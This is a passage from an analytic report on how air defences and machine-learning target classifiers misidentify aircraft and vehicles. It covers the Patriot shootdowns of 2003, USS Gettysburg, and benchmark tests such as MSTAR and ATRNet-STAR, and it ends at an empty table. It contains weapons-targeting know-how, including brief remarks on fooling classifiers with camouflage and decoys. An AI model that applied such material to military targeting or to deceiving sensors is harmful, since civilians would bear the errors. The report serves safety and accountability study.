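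Kazakhstan's interim findings of December 2025 went further. OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash* reports that investigators presumed parts of a warhead had damaged the aircraft but could not establish where the warhead came from. MTM's *Joint Opinion of Experts of Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Russia, and ICAO* notes that Russia's president had already linked the weapon to his country's air defences. The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage* says that a commission with members from Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan and Russia was due to reach its final technical conclusions within months.

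The interim findings support the conclusion that a weapon hit the airliner. But until investigators identify the unit that fired, they cannot reconstruct what its operators saw, whether they interrogated the transponder, or whether they mistook the airliner for one of the drones Ukraine was sending into Russia at the time. The case is evidence that air defences endanger airliners, but it does not yet show whether a rule, an operator or a broken sensor was responsible.

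### The Tornado and the criteria for missiles

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main task was to stop ballistic missiles, but a battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions. On the night of 22 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base after a mission, killing both crew members.

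The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains why the software classified the aircraft as a missile. The software classified targets by flight profile and other characteristics, including the absence of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

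A generic list is broad because each range on it has to cover different kinds of missile. Suppose, as an invented example, that one missile dives at 250 to 400 metres per second and another at 600 to 900. A single range that covers both runs from 250 to 900, which includes speeds at which neither missile dives. Doing the same for height and angle of descent makes the list broader still. Widening the ranges makes the battery less likely to miss an unfamiliar missile but more likely to mistake an aircraft for one.

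The Tornado met the criteria at about 18,000 feet, as it began its descent towards the air base, and the battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew. The board concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft once its path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew had about a minute to decide.

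A reply in the encrypted military Mode 4 would have prevented both the classification and the attack. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because its IFF had lost power without any warning to the aircrew. The ground crew had checked the equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The aircrew therefore had no reason to use the procedure for returning without IFF.

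Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and had only a limited view of other air traffic. The published return routes did not take the Patriots' positions into account.

A person was in the loop throughout, since the crew decided to launch. But the crew had little evidence apart from the software's label and the missing IFF reply, which was already one of the criteria behind the label. Checking the IFF after reading the label therefore gave them less independent confirmation than it seemed to.

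British and American investigators differed in emphasis. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause and listed the wide criteria and the rules of engagement alongside the IFF failure. The British account is the better guide to civilian risk because the faulty transponder explains only why this Tornado lost its protection. No airliner could have given the encrypted reply that the board believed would have saved the jet.

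### The F/A-18 and the false missile track

In the second Patriot case, in April 2003, a battery fired at what its crew believed was an Iraqi ballistic missile and killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who studied both shootdowns for the service, attributes the original track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. There was no ballistic missile, so the error began with a false detection rather than with a real aircraft that fit the list.

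After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready, which gave people time for a second look. When the false track appeared, the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired.

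Patriot's newer interceptor switches on its own seeker as it nears the predicted position of its target. Hawley believes that it searched for the missile, found the F/A-18 instead and homed in on it. The pilot could have died even with a working transponder, because nobody had interrogated his aircraft as the target. US Central Command gave a simpler explanation, concluding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet for an incoming missile, according to a 2004 Washington Post article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

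The two accounts differ on what went wrong. Better recognition of aircraft might have helped if operators mistook the aircraft for a missile, but if the software created a missile track from interference, the crew needed a way to find out that the track was false. Hawley is more specific and explains how an order meant to delay a decision caused the launch. The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the director, which Hawley thought unfair because the board judged him with hindsight.

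Both accidents stemmed partly from how the Army had used Patriot since the 1991 Gulf War. Designers had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were not a concern. Hawley had warned in 1992 against relying on that mode in airspace full of other aircraft. The Army instead reduced its crews' training and experience. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing that acknowledged officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

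The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, gives a rare indication of how many aircraft were at risk. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot batteries made 11 engagements, nine against real ballistic missiles and two that hit friendly aircraft by mistake. This means 18% of the decisions to fire were wrong, although a pilot's risk of being hit on any one flight was only about 1 in 20,500.

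Both figures can be true because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The board estimated that batteries had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could produce an accident. It also found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. It recommended giving operators more control over Patriot and using measures that did not depend on IFF, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.

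After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot launch, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that getting approval often takes too long against a ballistic missile and that, luckily, Iraq fired no more of them. The rule probably protected pilots, but its risk to troops on the ground was never tested in the war.

### USS *Gettysburg* and the F-15s over Kuwait

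In December 2024, the *Gettysburg*, a ship of the same class as the *Vincennes*, mistakenly fired at two F/A-18Fs returning to their aircraft carrier and hit one. The ship had reached the Red Sea four days earlier to join the carrier, whose group was fighting the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Before firing, the crew had spent several hours defending the group against drones and cruise missiles. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew had identified the jet they hit as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile.

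Much of the equipment that should have prevented this was unreliable. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes weeks of IFF faults and outages in Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The carrier group had left the IFF faults largely uncorrected. The Washington Times reports that a new watch then took over without knowing about the fault, and that the returning jets appeared as unknown contacts. Other data should have shown that they were friendly.

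Both crew members in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit. The missile fired at the second jet deactivated before reaching it. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and word of a possible mistake spread while there was still time to fire. That information did not reach the right people quickly enough to change what the ship was doing.

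Navy investigators were harsher than Fogarty had been. Task & Purpose quotes their finding that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They added that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. As in 1988, people fired on an aircraft although information that should have stopped them was available. The ship's sensors were working well in 1988, but the *Gettysburg*'s crew had to use systems that had been failing for weeks.

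The loss of three F-15Es over Kuwait may not have involved a ground-based weapon. US Central Command's statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) at first said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. According to a later account, Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances*, neither Central Command nor Kuwait had confirmed which platform or weapon was involved.

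If a fighter did fire, the case bears on one of Fogarty's recommendations. He called visual identification the only positive means of telling friendly or commercial aircraft from potentially hostile ones. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* puts the attack within visual range. If so, being close enough to see the aircraft did not prevent the attack. The outlet also considers a deliberate attack but finds that hard to believe. Without an official finding, the case is weak evidence about identification by sight or by radar.

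### What the friendly cases show about civilians

Friendly aircraft have encrypted IFF, military networks that share their location, and routes planned by their own headquarters. Battery crews also have a strong motive to avoid killing colleagues. When these protections fail together, as they did for the Tornado, the aircraft is briefly in much the same position as an airliner that a battery interrogates only in military modes.

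The mechanisms behind the friendly-fire cases would therefore also apply to civil aircraft in the same airspace. Broad criteria for identifying missiles can include any aircraft that descends towards a battery. Interference can produce a false target, and an interceptor's seeker may then lock on to whatever is nearby. A crew starting its watch may not know that a sensor is broken.

The 41,000 sorties of 2003 were military flights, so the rate of one loss in 20,500 is not an estimate of the risk to an airliner. Fighters return from battle at irregular times and often fly directly towards the ships and batteries that might shoot at them. Airliners mostly cruise high, on published routes, with civil transponders switched on, and controllers can keep them out of a war zone altogether. The risk could be far lower for an airliner at cruising height, but higher for one climbing out of an airport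 near a missile battery with a nervous crew.

The remedies also differ in how well they protect civilian aircraft. After reviewing the Tornado inquiry, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended checking IFF after take-off and making the cockpit warning cover every kind of failure. Both steps protect aircraft that have military transponders. Tighter missile criteria and a working link to somebody who has the civil flight schedule protect both military and civilian aircraft. Fogarty recommended that airliners climb to at least 25,000 feet before crossing the Gulf, because he thought a warship's crew would be unlikely to treat an aircraft at that height as a threat.

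### Misidentification without an automatic classifier

Evidence from other kinds of attack makes it doubtful that removing the classifying software and leaving identification to people would solve the problem seen in the Patriot cases. Larry Lewis, an analyst who briefed the Defense Science Board on Patriot's performance, reviewed more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm, which show that people repeatedly mistake civilians for combatants even when no automatic classifier is involved. The analysis of Afghanistan that Work cites supports the same conclusion.

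Flight 655 is partly comparable to these incidents. Aegis gave the crew measurements, but crew members labelled the aircraft an F-14 and wrongly reported that it was descending. The software did not match the contact to a stored description of a fighter or recommend an attack. A more automated ship might have avoided those two errors, but it would also have needed a rule for recognising an airliner.

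A review that covers only harmful incidents cannot show how often people misidentify objects. Suppose that 1,000 of 2,000 such incidents involved misidentification. The error rate would be 5% if there had been 20,000 decisions to attack, but 0.5% if there had been 200,000. The count also omits cases in which a soldier looked again and held fire. To compare people with software, both would have to judge similar contacts with similar information, which combat records seldom allow.

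The incidents also involve different judgements from those in air defence. An aircraft crew watching people on the ground may have to decide whether an object is a rifle or a tool, while a ship's crew has to interpret a moving symbol. Reducing one kind of error would not necessarily reduce the other equally. Lewis's review does establish that human judgement cannot serve as an error-free standard for measuring a machine.

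### The decisions that nobody investigated

Investigators of a failure rarely learn how many similar decisions were correct, but Fogarty's report gives some idea. In the month before the *Vincennes* fired, American ships in the region issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones. The area's control centre handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week that July. Crews must have recognised or disregarded nearly all the airliners they saw, although nobody recorded how many they had assessed.

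Challenging an aircraft can itself be dangerous. In June 1988 the frigate USS *Halyburton* challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and nearly hit another civil aircraft. Nobody fired, so the incident would count as a success if only shootdowns were measured.

Armed forces publish few reports of near misses, so outsiders cannot tell whether a shootdown was a freak event or a common error that is usually caught in time. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriot crews almost fired on friendly aircraft during the 1991 war. He adds that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of later software, particularly when events departed from the script.

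Even thorough investigations left gaps in the public record. The recorders on the *Vincennes* captured what the system measured and many of the buttons that operators pressed, but not what the captain and his adviser had on their displays. Investigators had no tapes from the other ships, and Iran had not supplied the flight recorder. The military removed most of the rules of engagement from the public version of Fogarty's report, and the Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified.

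The responsible state often controls the evidence. American officers investigated the *Vincennes*, Iranian officials investigated Flight 752, and Russia had members on the commission for Flight 8243. These investigators have better access than outsiders, but they also have reasons to protect their own side. Crowe, for instance, wrote that Iran bore the principal responsibility for the loss of Flight 655 because it had let an airliner fly into a battle. Fogarty also found no culpable conduct by American personnel.

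Recorded data can limit this bias. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first told the public the airliner was diving, outside its air corridor and travelling at more than 500 miles per hour. Fogarty's investigation, though run by the same military, contradicted all three claims. Its factual findings on speed, altitude and route therefore deserve more confidence than its judgement that nobody was to blame. For Flight 752, outsiders have less independent data to help them separate factual findings from judgements about blame.

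## Tests of machine-learning classifiers on military and civilian objects

The British board of inquiry could explain why Patriot's software classified a Tornado as a missile because it could read the criteria engineers had written and see that they were too broad. A learned classifier has no such list, so investigators have to test it to find out what it responds to. Many of the public tests use radar images, photographs or video of vehicles.

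### From labelled images to a percentage

Developers start with a set of images and a label for each, such as "tank", "truck" or "bus". They usually train a neural network, which combines the pixel values through many layers of arithmetic and produces a score for each class. The arithmetic depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. Training compares the scores with the correct label, changes the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the result, and repeats this many times over all the training images. Developers then test the network on labelled images kept out of training.

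The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns them into positive shares that sum to one. For n classes with scores s₁ to sₙ, the share of class i is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)),

where exp(s) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power s. Suppose an image scores 4 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for bus. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the shares are about 94%, 5% and 2%. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the share that the correct class received. If the image shows a tank, the penalty is 0.07. If it shows a truck, the penalty is 3.07, so a confident mistake changes the weights much more.

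These shares depend only on the differences between the scores, even though they look like probabilities. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 also give 94%, 5% and 2%, because subtracting 10 from every score divides every exponential by the same amount. If the network receives an image of a combine harvester, which was not in its training data, all three scores may be very low. But if "tank" is still three points ahead of "truck" and four ahead of "bus", the software, which has no "none of these" option, reports a tank with 94% confidence. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes traditional classifiers in general as having to put every input into one of their trained classes.

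### What engineers gain and lose

A checklist for land vehicles might test length, height and heat. A neural network can use many more details together, such as the spacing of the wheels and how a turret scatters radar waves, without anyone having to describe them in advance. Developers can also train it to recognize civilian classes, such as ferries, which a library of approved targets leaves out. This is an improvement for civilians, provided the developers have collected enough images of each class.

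Nobody can read the criteria that a machine-learning classifier uses, and testing cannot fully make up for this. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) point out that testers cannot feasibly try every possible image. Even a small grey image of 128 by 128 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, has more than 10^39,000 possible versions. Heat maps can show which parts of an image are most closely associated with a label, but somebody must look through large numbers of them to find a pattern in the errors.

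### The MSTAR benchmark

The best-known test of target recognition is MSTAR, a set of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images that two US defence research agencies released in the 1990s. SAR combines echoes from many points along an aircraft's path into a detailed picture. It works in nearly all weather and light (*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, 2025), which explains much of its military appeal.

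*Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) lists the ten vehicles in the public images: four armoured personnel carriers, two tanks, an artillery vehicle, an anti-aircraft vehicle, a truck and a bulldozer. Only the truck and the bulldozer have close civilian counterparts, so even a perfect score would show little about how a classifier would label ordinary traffic.

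Under the standard conditions, networks train on images that the radar took looking down at 17 degrees and are tested on images taken at 15 degrees. They now score about 99%. The two angles are so close that most test images have a near equivalent in the training set.

Scores fall when test conditions differ more from training conditions. *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification* (2017) tested classifiers on individual vehicles that had appeared in training and on others of the same types that had not. A basic network identified 90.5% of the familiar vehicles and 84.1% of the unfamiliar ones. A better training method raised these figures to 96.2% and 89.8%, but the gap remained 6.4 percentage points.

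### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

A network will use anything in the images that separates the classes, including the ground around the vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and then trained and tested a modern network on these frames. The network identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A network shown only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings scored 98.5%.

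A network can therefore score well using either source of information, and the score alone doesn't show which one it used. Shaya cites an earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues on a network trained on whole images. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when they removed the background, and to 27% when they covered the vehicle.

*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) argues that MSTAR normally hides a network's reliance on background because the backgrounds in its training and test images are so similar. In a war the backgrounds would differ. A network that associates a certain kind of ground with tanks could label a tractor on similar ground as a tank, and its developers could not have predicted this from a 99% benchmark score.

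### Forty kinds of civilian vehicle

In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) set out to replace MSTAR with a harder dataset. The team, from China's National University of Defense Technology, used a drone to collect radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings, including a city, a factory and woodland. The types include cars, buses, trucks and special-purpose vehicles. The project took nearly two years, with 14 people labelling the images for about four months, which helps explain why such data is scarce.

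They then tested ten classifiers, first on images like the training images and then on images with one condition changed at a time. The table gives the best result for each test. Random guessing would score about 2.5%.

| Difference between training and test images | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random division of the same images) | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | 84.6% |
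| Downward angle, 15° in training and 30° in the test | 63.2% |
| Downward angle, 15° in training and 45° in the test | 45.1% |
| Downward angle, 15° in training and 60° in the test | 21.3% |
| Setting, open ground in training and cluttered ground in the test | 33.6% |
| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 29.0% |

The top figure probably overstates how well the networks perform. Shaya warns that radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set. The lowest figures understate what the networks can do, since a sensible developer would collect images from more than one angle and from every side, but they show how much performance depends on doing so.

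The new images did not remove the background problem. When Shaya repeated the masking experiment on a random division of ATRNet-STAR, a network that was never shown the vehicle still identified it correctly 63.3% of the time. Background helped the network in familiar settings but lowered accuracy in unfamiliar ones, where a network trained on whole images scored 22.8% and one trained on the vehicle alone scored 30.8%.

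Removing the background therefore helps, but the network was still wrong in more than two-thirds of cases. *IRASNet* (2024) notes that the parameters needed to cut a vehicle out of its image differ from one set of images to another, and instead trains the network to suppress background features internally. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the best result on new settings, 33.6%, came from a network that also learned to separate vehicle from background.

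Training on more radar images did not solve the problem either. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a network that other researchers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It relied more on the background than a network first trained on ordinary photographs. With the vehicles removed from ATRNet-STAR images, SARATR-X scored 67.5% and the other network scored 63.3%. The two were about equally accurate on complete images, so the difference would not have shown up in the ordinary benchmark score.

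All these tests measure whether a classifier can identify the type of civilian vehicle in an image, not whether it can tell that the vehicle is civilian. Liu and colleagues came closer to testing this when they combined their 40 types with the ten MSTAR vehicles, and the best network scored 85.2%. That score counts mistaking one car for another as an error, just like mistaking a car for a tank. The two sets of images also came from different radars about 30 years apart, so a network could separate military from civilian vehicles by image differences unrelated to the vehicles.

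### Missing angles and missing classes

An armed force will never have images of every vehicle from every angle. Shaya measured the effect of such gaps by training networks on ATRNet-STAR images taken at some downward angles and testing them on images taken at others, keeping the number of training images constant. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the training images over more angles did not help, because fewer of them then came from the angle nearest the test angle.

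More worryingly, Shaya found that adding 60-degree images of some vehicles made a network worse at recognising others at that angle. Shaya gave the network images of 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees, and of the other ten types at 15 degrees only. At 60 degrees, it recognised those ten types 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it had no 60-degree images of any type.

The network assigned 89.5% of the images of incomplete types to one of the 30 complete ones. Shaya suggests that it had learned to associate the look of a 60-degree image with the types it had seen at that angle. Armed forces have more reason to photograph enemy tanks from every angle than to photograph farm machinery. If their image libraries have that imbalance, the same effect would make a classifier more likely to label civilian vehicles as military, although an all-civilian dataset can't test this directly.

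Shaya proposes that software compare the radar's angle, which is always known, with that of the nearest stored image of each candidate type, and refer the case to an analyst when the gap is large. This requires an analyst and time to wait for an answer, but not a better network.

### Photographs and video from military settings

Accuracy also depends on conditions in tests with cameras. Alblas and colleagues tested a general-purpose model that matches pictures with words, without special training for the task, on 289 images of military vehicles cut from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The model correctly identified the kind of vehicle in 81% of cases in one video, 88% in another and 45% in the third. The researchers link the variation to video quality. Testing on only the first two videos would have led a developer to greatly overestimate the model's accuracy on the third.

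In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that have to find objects in a wider scene. Their 3,316 video frames came from military sites in France and Norway and included snow, rain, trees blocking the view and some very small targets. The footage could not have been in the training data of any of the publicly available models. The best model approached 30% average precision, a measure that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct.

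Further training on civilian drone footage improved detection from the air but worsened it from the ground. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. Armed forces that have such images may well do better than 30%, but they seldom publish their results. The study also merged tanks, military trucks, cars and vans into a single "vehicle" class so that it could use models trained on civilian data. Even a high score would therefore not have shown that a detector could tell military vehicles from civilian ones.

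Two related studies did test a network on separating military vehicles from civilian ones. *Quantum-Cognitive Tunnelling Neural Networks for Military-Civilian Vehicle Classification and Sentiment Analysis* (2025) explains that trucks are hard to classify because many European-made military trucks have the same chassis and much the same cab as civilian models from manufacturers such as Iveco and Tatra. Its dataset combines 1,860 pictures of military vehicles with truck pictures from an existing research collection, so a network could again learn differences between the collections as well as between the vehicles.

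*Quantum-Tunnelling Oscillators for Cognitive Modelling and Neural Computation* (2026) emphasizes the errors that could lead a drone to strike a civilian truck. The rate of these errors is the right figure to look for, because overall accuracy can obscure it. If a test contains 900 military and 100 civilian vehicles, a classifier that labels everything "military" scores 90% but misidentifies every civilian vehicle.

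### A classifier for flight paths

Learned classifiers can also work from movement. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, whose rules for recognising an attack were described earlier, first trains three classifiers to identify the type of aircraft. Their inputs include height, speed, acceleration, turn rate and the size of the radar echo. The training data consists of 500 simulated flights for each of eight types. The combined system identified the type correctly 88% of the time.

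The simulation gave airliners and bombers nearly the same movement limits, so movement does little to distinguish them. Both fly at 75 to 105 metres per second and turn at the same rates, although the airliner can climb somewhat faster. An average over eight types can also be high despite poor results on two of them. A classifier that identified six types perfectly and told the other two apart at about chance level would also average about 88%.

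The simulated speeds are also a problem. The hypothetical airliner from the earlier section cruises at 230 metres per second, more than twice the simulated maximum for its type. Of the eight types, only the fighter and the air-to-air missile have limits that allow that speed at the airliner's height of 10 km. It is uncertain how the classifiers would label it, but the training data gives them no basis for labelling it an airliner. A person reading a checklist with the same limits would notice the mistake at once.

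### Rejecting unknown objects

The obvious way to handle images like the combine harvester's is to let the software label them "unknown". The simplest method rejects any image whose highest share is below a cut-off, but the harvester received 94%, so it would often pass. Other methods use information that softmax discards, such as how large the scores are or how closely the image resembles the training examples.

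*Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) describes software that classifies drones by how closely their radio signals resemble those of known types. A neural network turns each signal into a list of numbers, and the software measures the distance from that list to the average for each known type, allowing for how much the type normally varies. It rejects a signal as unknown if the distance to the nearest type exceeds that type's average distance by more than three standard deviations. If the distances follow a normal distribution, this wrongly rejects about one known drone in 740. The calculation does not show how many unknown drones the software accepts as known, because that depends on how similar they are to the known types.

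In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) tested how well neural networks reject vehicles that are not targets in radar images. The researchers, two of whom work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, trained the networks to recognise ten targets and respond weakly to three other vehicles, then tested them on vehicles that were not in the training data. Most of the training images were simulated because real ones are expensive.

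| Training | Known targets named correctly | Separation of known from unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One network, simulated images only | 43% | 0.82 |
| One network, plus 250 real images | 86% | 0.91 |
| 25 networks averaged, plus 250 real images | 92% | 0.95 |

The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen known target produces a stronger response than a randomly chosen unknown vehicle, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Despite a value of 0.95, overall accuracy was 74% once Flynn and colleagues had set a cut-off and included the unknown vehicles, or 76% with a more complex method of combining the networks. Many of the errors were unknown vehicles that the system labelled as one of two particular targets.

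Success at detecting unknown objects also depends on which objects are unknown. In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, Lee and Kim (2024) trained a network on five of the ten MSTAR vehicles and treated the other five as unknown. A distance method separated the two groups well, scoring 0.91 on the same scale. When they swapped the groups, the score fell to 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Their own modification raised this to 0.63 but lowered the 0.91 to 0.87.

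The amount of training data also mattered. Trained on all of it, the original distance method accepted 99% of known vehicles but rejected only 9% of unknown ones. Trained on a tenth of it, the method rejected every unknown vehicle but also 98% of known ones. The second version would be safe for civilians but useless as a weapon, so its developers would soon loosen the cut-off. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) found that more examples per class improved the rejection of withheld MSTAR vehicles but made little difference for other kinds of unknown image.

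An armed force can't list in advance every civilian object its classifier will have to process. The five or ten unknown vehicles in a rejection test are therefore a sample from a very large and varied population, and Lee and Kim's swap suggests that a different sample could produce a very different result.

### When confidence is wrong

A classifier is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Operators need good calibration to know when to look again. Flynn and colleagues describe overconfidence about unfamiliar targets as one of the main drawbacks of neural networks.

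One common correction is to divide every score by a constant before applying softmax. In the tank example, dividing the scores by two changes the probabilities from 94%, 5% and 2% to about 74%, 16% and 10%. Developers choose the constant so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled examples kept out of training. The order of the classes stays the same, and confidence for the combine harvester also falls to 74%, so it is no easier to tell the harvester from a real tank.

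The hardest cases are unfamiliar objects that closely resemble a known class. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) measured this with photographs of birds. A classifier with a rejection rule mistakenly accepted 16% of all the birds from unknown species, and 44% of those to which it had given at least 90% confidence. Vehicle classifiers that use the same softmax function would be prone to the same error with a tracked harvester, which resembles a tracked military vehicle.

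Calibration can also fail when the mix of objects changes. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of tanks and 5% of trucks as tanks. In a test with equal numbers of each, 95% of its "tank" labels are correct. On a road with 99 trucks for every tank, only 16% are correct, even though the classifier's error rates for tanks and trucks are the same. Developers can correct for this if they know the mix in advance, but in a war they usually have to estimate it.

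### Combining models and sensors

A second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In Flynn and colleagues' tests, averaging 25 networks trained without real images reduced accuracy on known targets from 43% to 35%. The networks had all learned from the same simulations, and combining them reinforced their shared errors.

Different types of sensor are more likely to make different errors. If a camera and a radar each mistake 5% of tractors for tanks, and their mistakes are unrelated, a rule that requires both to agree would misidentify 0.25%. If both sensors mistake the same tractors for tanks, for example because those tractors are large and have tracks, the figure stays at 5%. The rule also misses more tanks. If each sensor independently finds 90% of them, both find only 81%.

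Extra information can help a network in some conditions and hurt it in others. Some of the networks in Liu and colleagues' tests used the phase of the radar waves (their position within each cycle) as well as their strength. One of these scored 29.7% in unfamiliar settings, compared with 16.5% for a good network that used strength alone. But when the radar's frequency band changed, it scored only 60.9%, compared with 88.4% for the strength-only network.

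The flight-path system combines its classifiers more cautiously. When they disagree, it can assign belief to a group of similar types instead of choosing one. An answer such as "bomber or airliner" would be less precise but much more useful to a crew than a wrong answer given with high confidence. However, it would protect the airliner only if the rules for firing treated it as a reason to wait.

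### Deception and changing conditions

Opponents will try to mislead a classifier with camouflage, which can hide a vehicle's features, and decoys, which can imitate them. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* notes that research on attacks against neural networks has found them sensitive to small shifts in a target's signature. Developers can add known disguises to the training set, but opponents can then try new ones.

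If soldiers start to disguise military trucks as delivery vans, both the disguise and the developers' response to it could put civilians at risk. Developers would have a reason to teach the classifier that some vans are military, but real vans would then resemble a military class more closely than before. A stricter cut-off for classifying a vehicle as military would protect the real vans but miss more disguised trucks.

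Conditions also change without any deceit. Colijn and Podar (2025) point out in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a white paper critical of such weapons, that surroundings and uniforms change during a conflict, so a classifier trained at the start gradually becomes less accurate. Burnt-out buildings, snow and improvised armour would all make it less accurate on images of vehicles.

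Retraining on recent images is the natural remedy, but the retrained classifier has new weights and needs new tests. Shaya's result with the partly filled library shows why a quick update could be harmful. Images from the front would probably include many more enemy vehicles than civilian ones, and a network could learn to associate the new conditions with enemy vehicles.

Wider testing can at least reveal some of these faults before use. Shaya recommends publishing results for the background alone and the vehicle alone beside every main score, which takes only two more training runs. Alblas and colleagues tried to automate the search for patterns in a classifier's errors. Their software groups test images by their surroundings, and a second model describes each group in a few words, so a tester might learn that most failures involve snow. The software identified artificial disturbances,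 such as blur, in pictures of dogs, but its descriptions of military images overlapped. They concluded that it might speed up human testing but was not ready to replace it.

### What the labels leave out

Liu and colleagues could label their vehicles reliably because they had hired and photographed them and recorded where each one stood. The labels describe the type of vehicle. Nobody recorded whether a vehicle was being used for military purposes, so tests on such images cannot measure whether a classifier recognizes military use.

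Suppose developers collect 1,000 images of one model of truck and record that 300 of the trucks were carrying ammunition under a closed cover. If nothing visible separates the two groups, the best possible network will report a 30% chance of ammunition for every truck of that model. This is perfectly calibrated for those 1,000 images, but it gives no information about which trucks are carrying ammunition. The 30% estimate would also be too high if the true share were 2% on another road or a week later.

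A "dual-use" class would not solve this. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of how language models make military decisions, quotes the US Defense Department's legal manual on such objects, which "are either military objectives or they are not". A network could learn visible signs of use, such as a gun mounted on a pickup. To test it fairly, developers would need pictures of the same vehicles in military and civilian use, labelled by someone who knew how each one was being used when the picture was taken.

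## Records of AI target recognition in recent wars

In a war, outsiders can rarely check what a weapon's software recognised before an attack. They have mostly wreckage, official statements and counts of the dead, whereas researchers can score a classifier on test images because somebody recorded what each vehicle was. The main cases differ in how much of the choice of target people left to the software.

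| Case | What people chose | What the software reportedly did |
|---|---|---|
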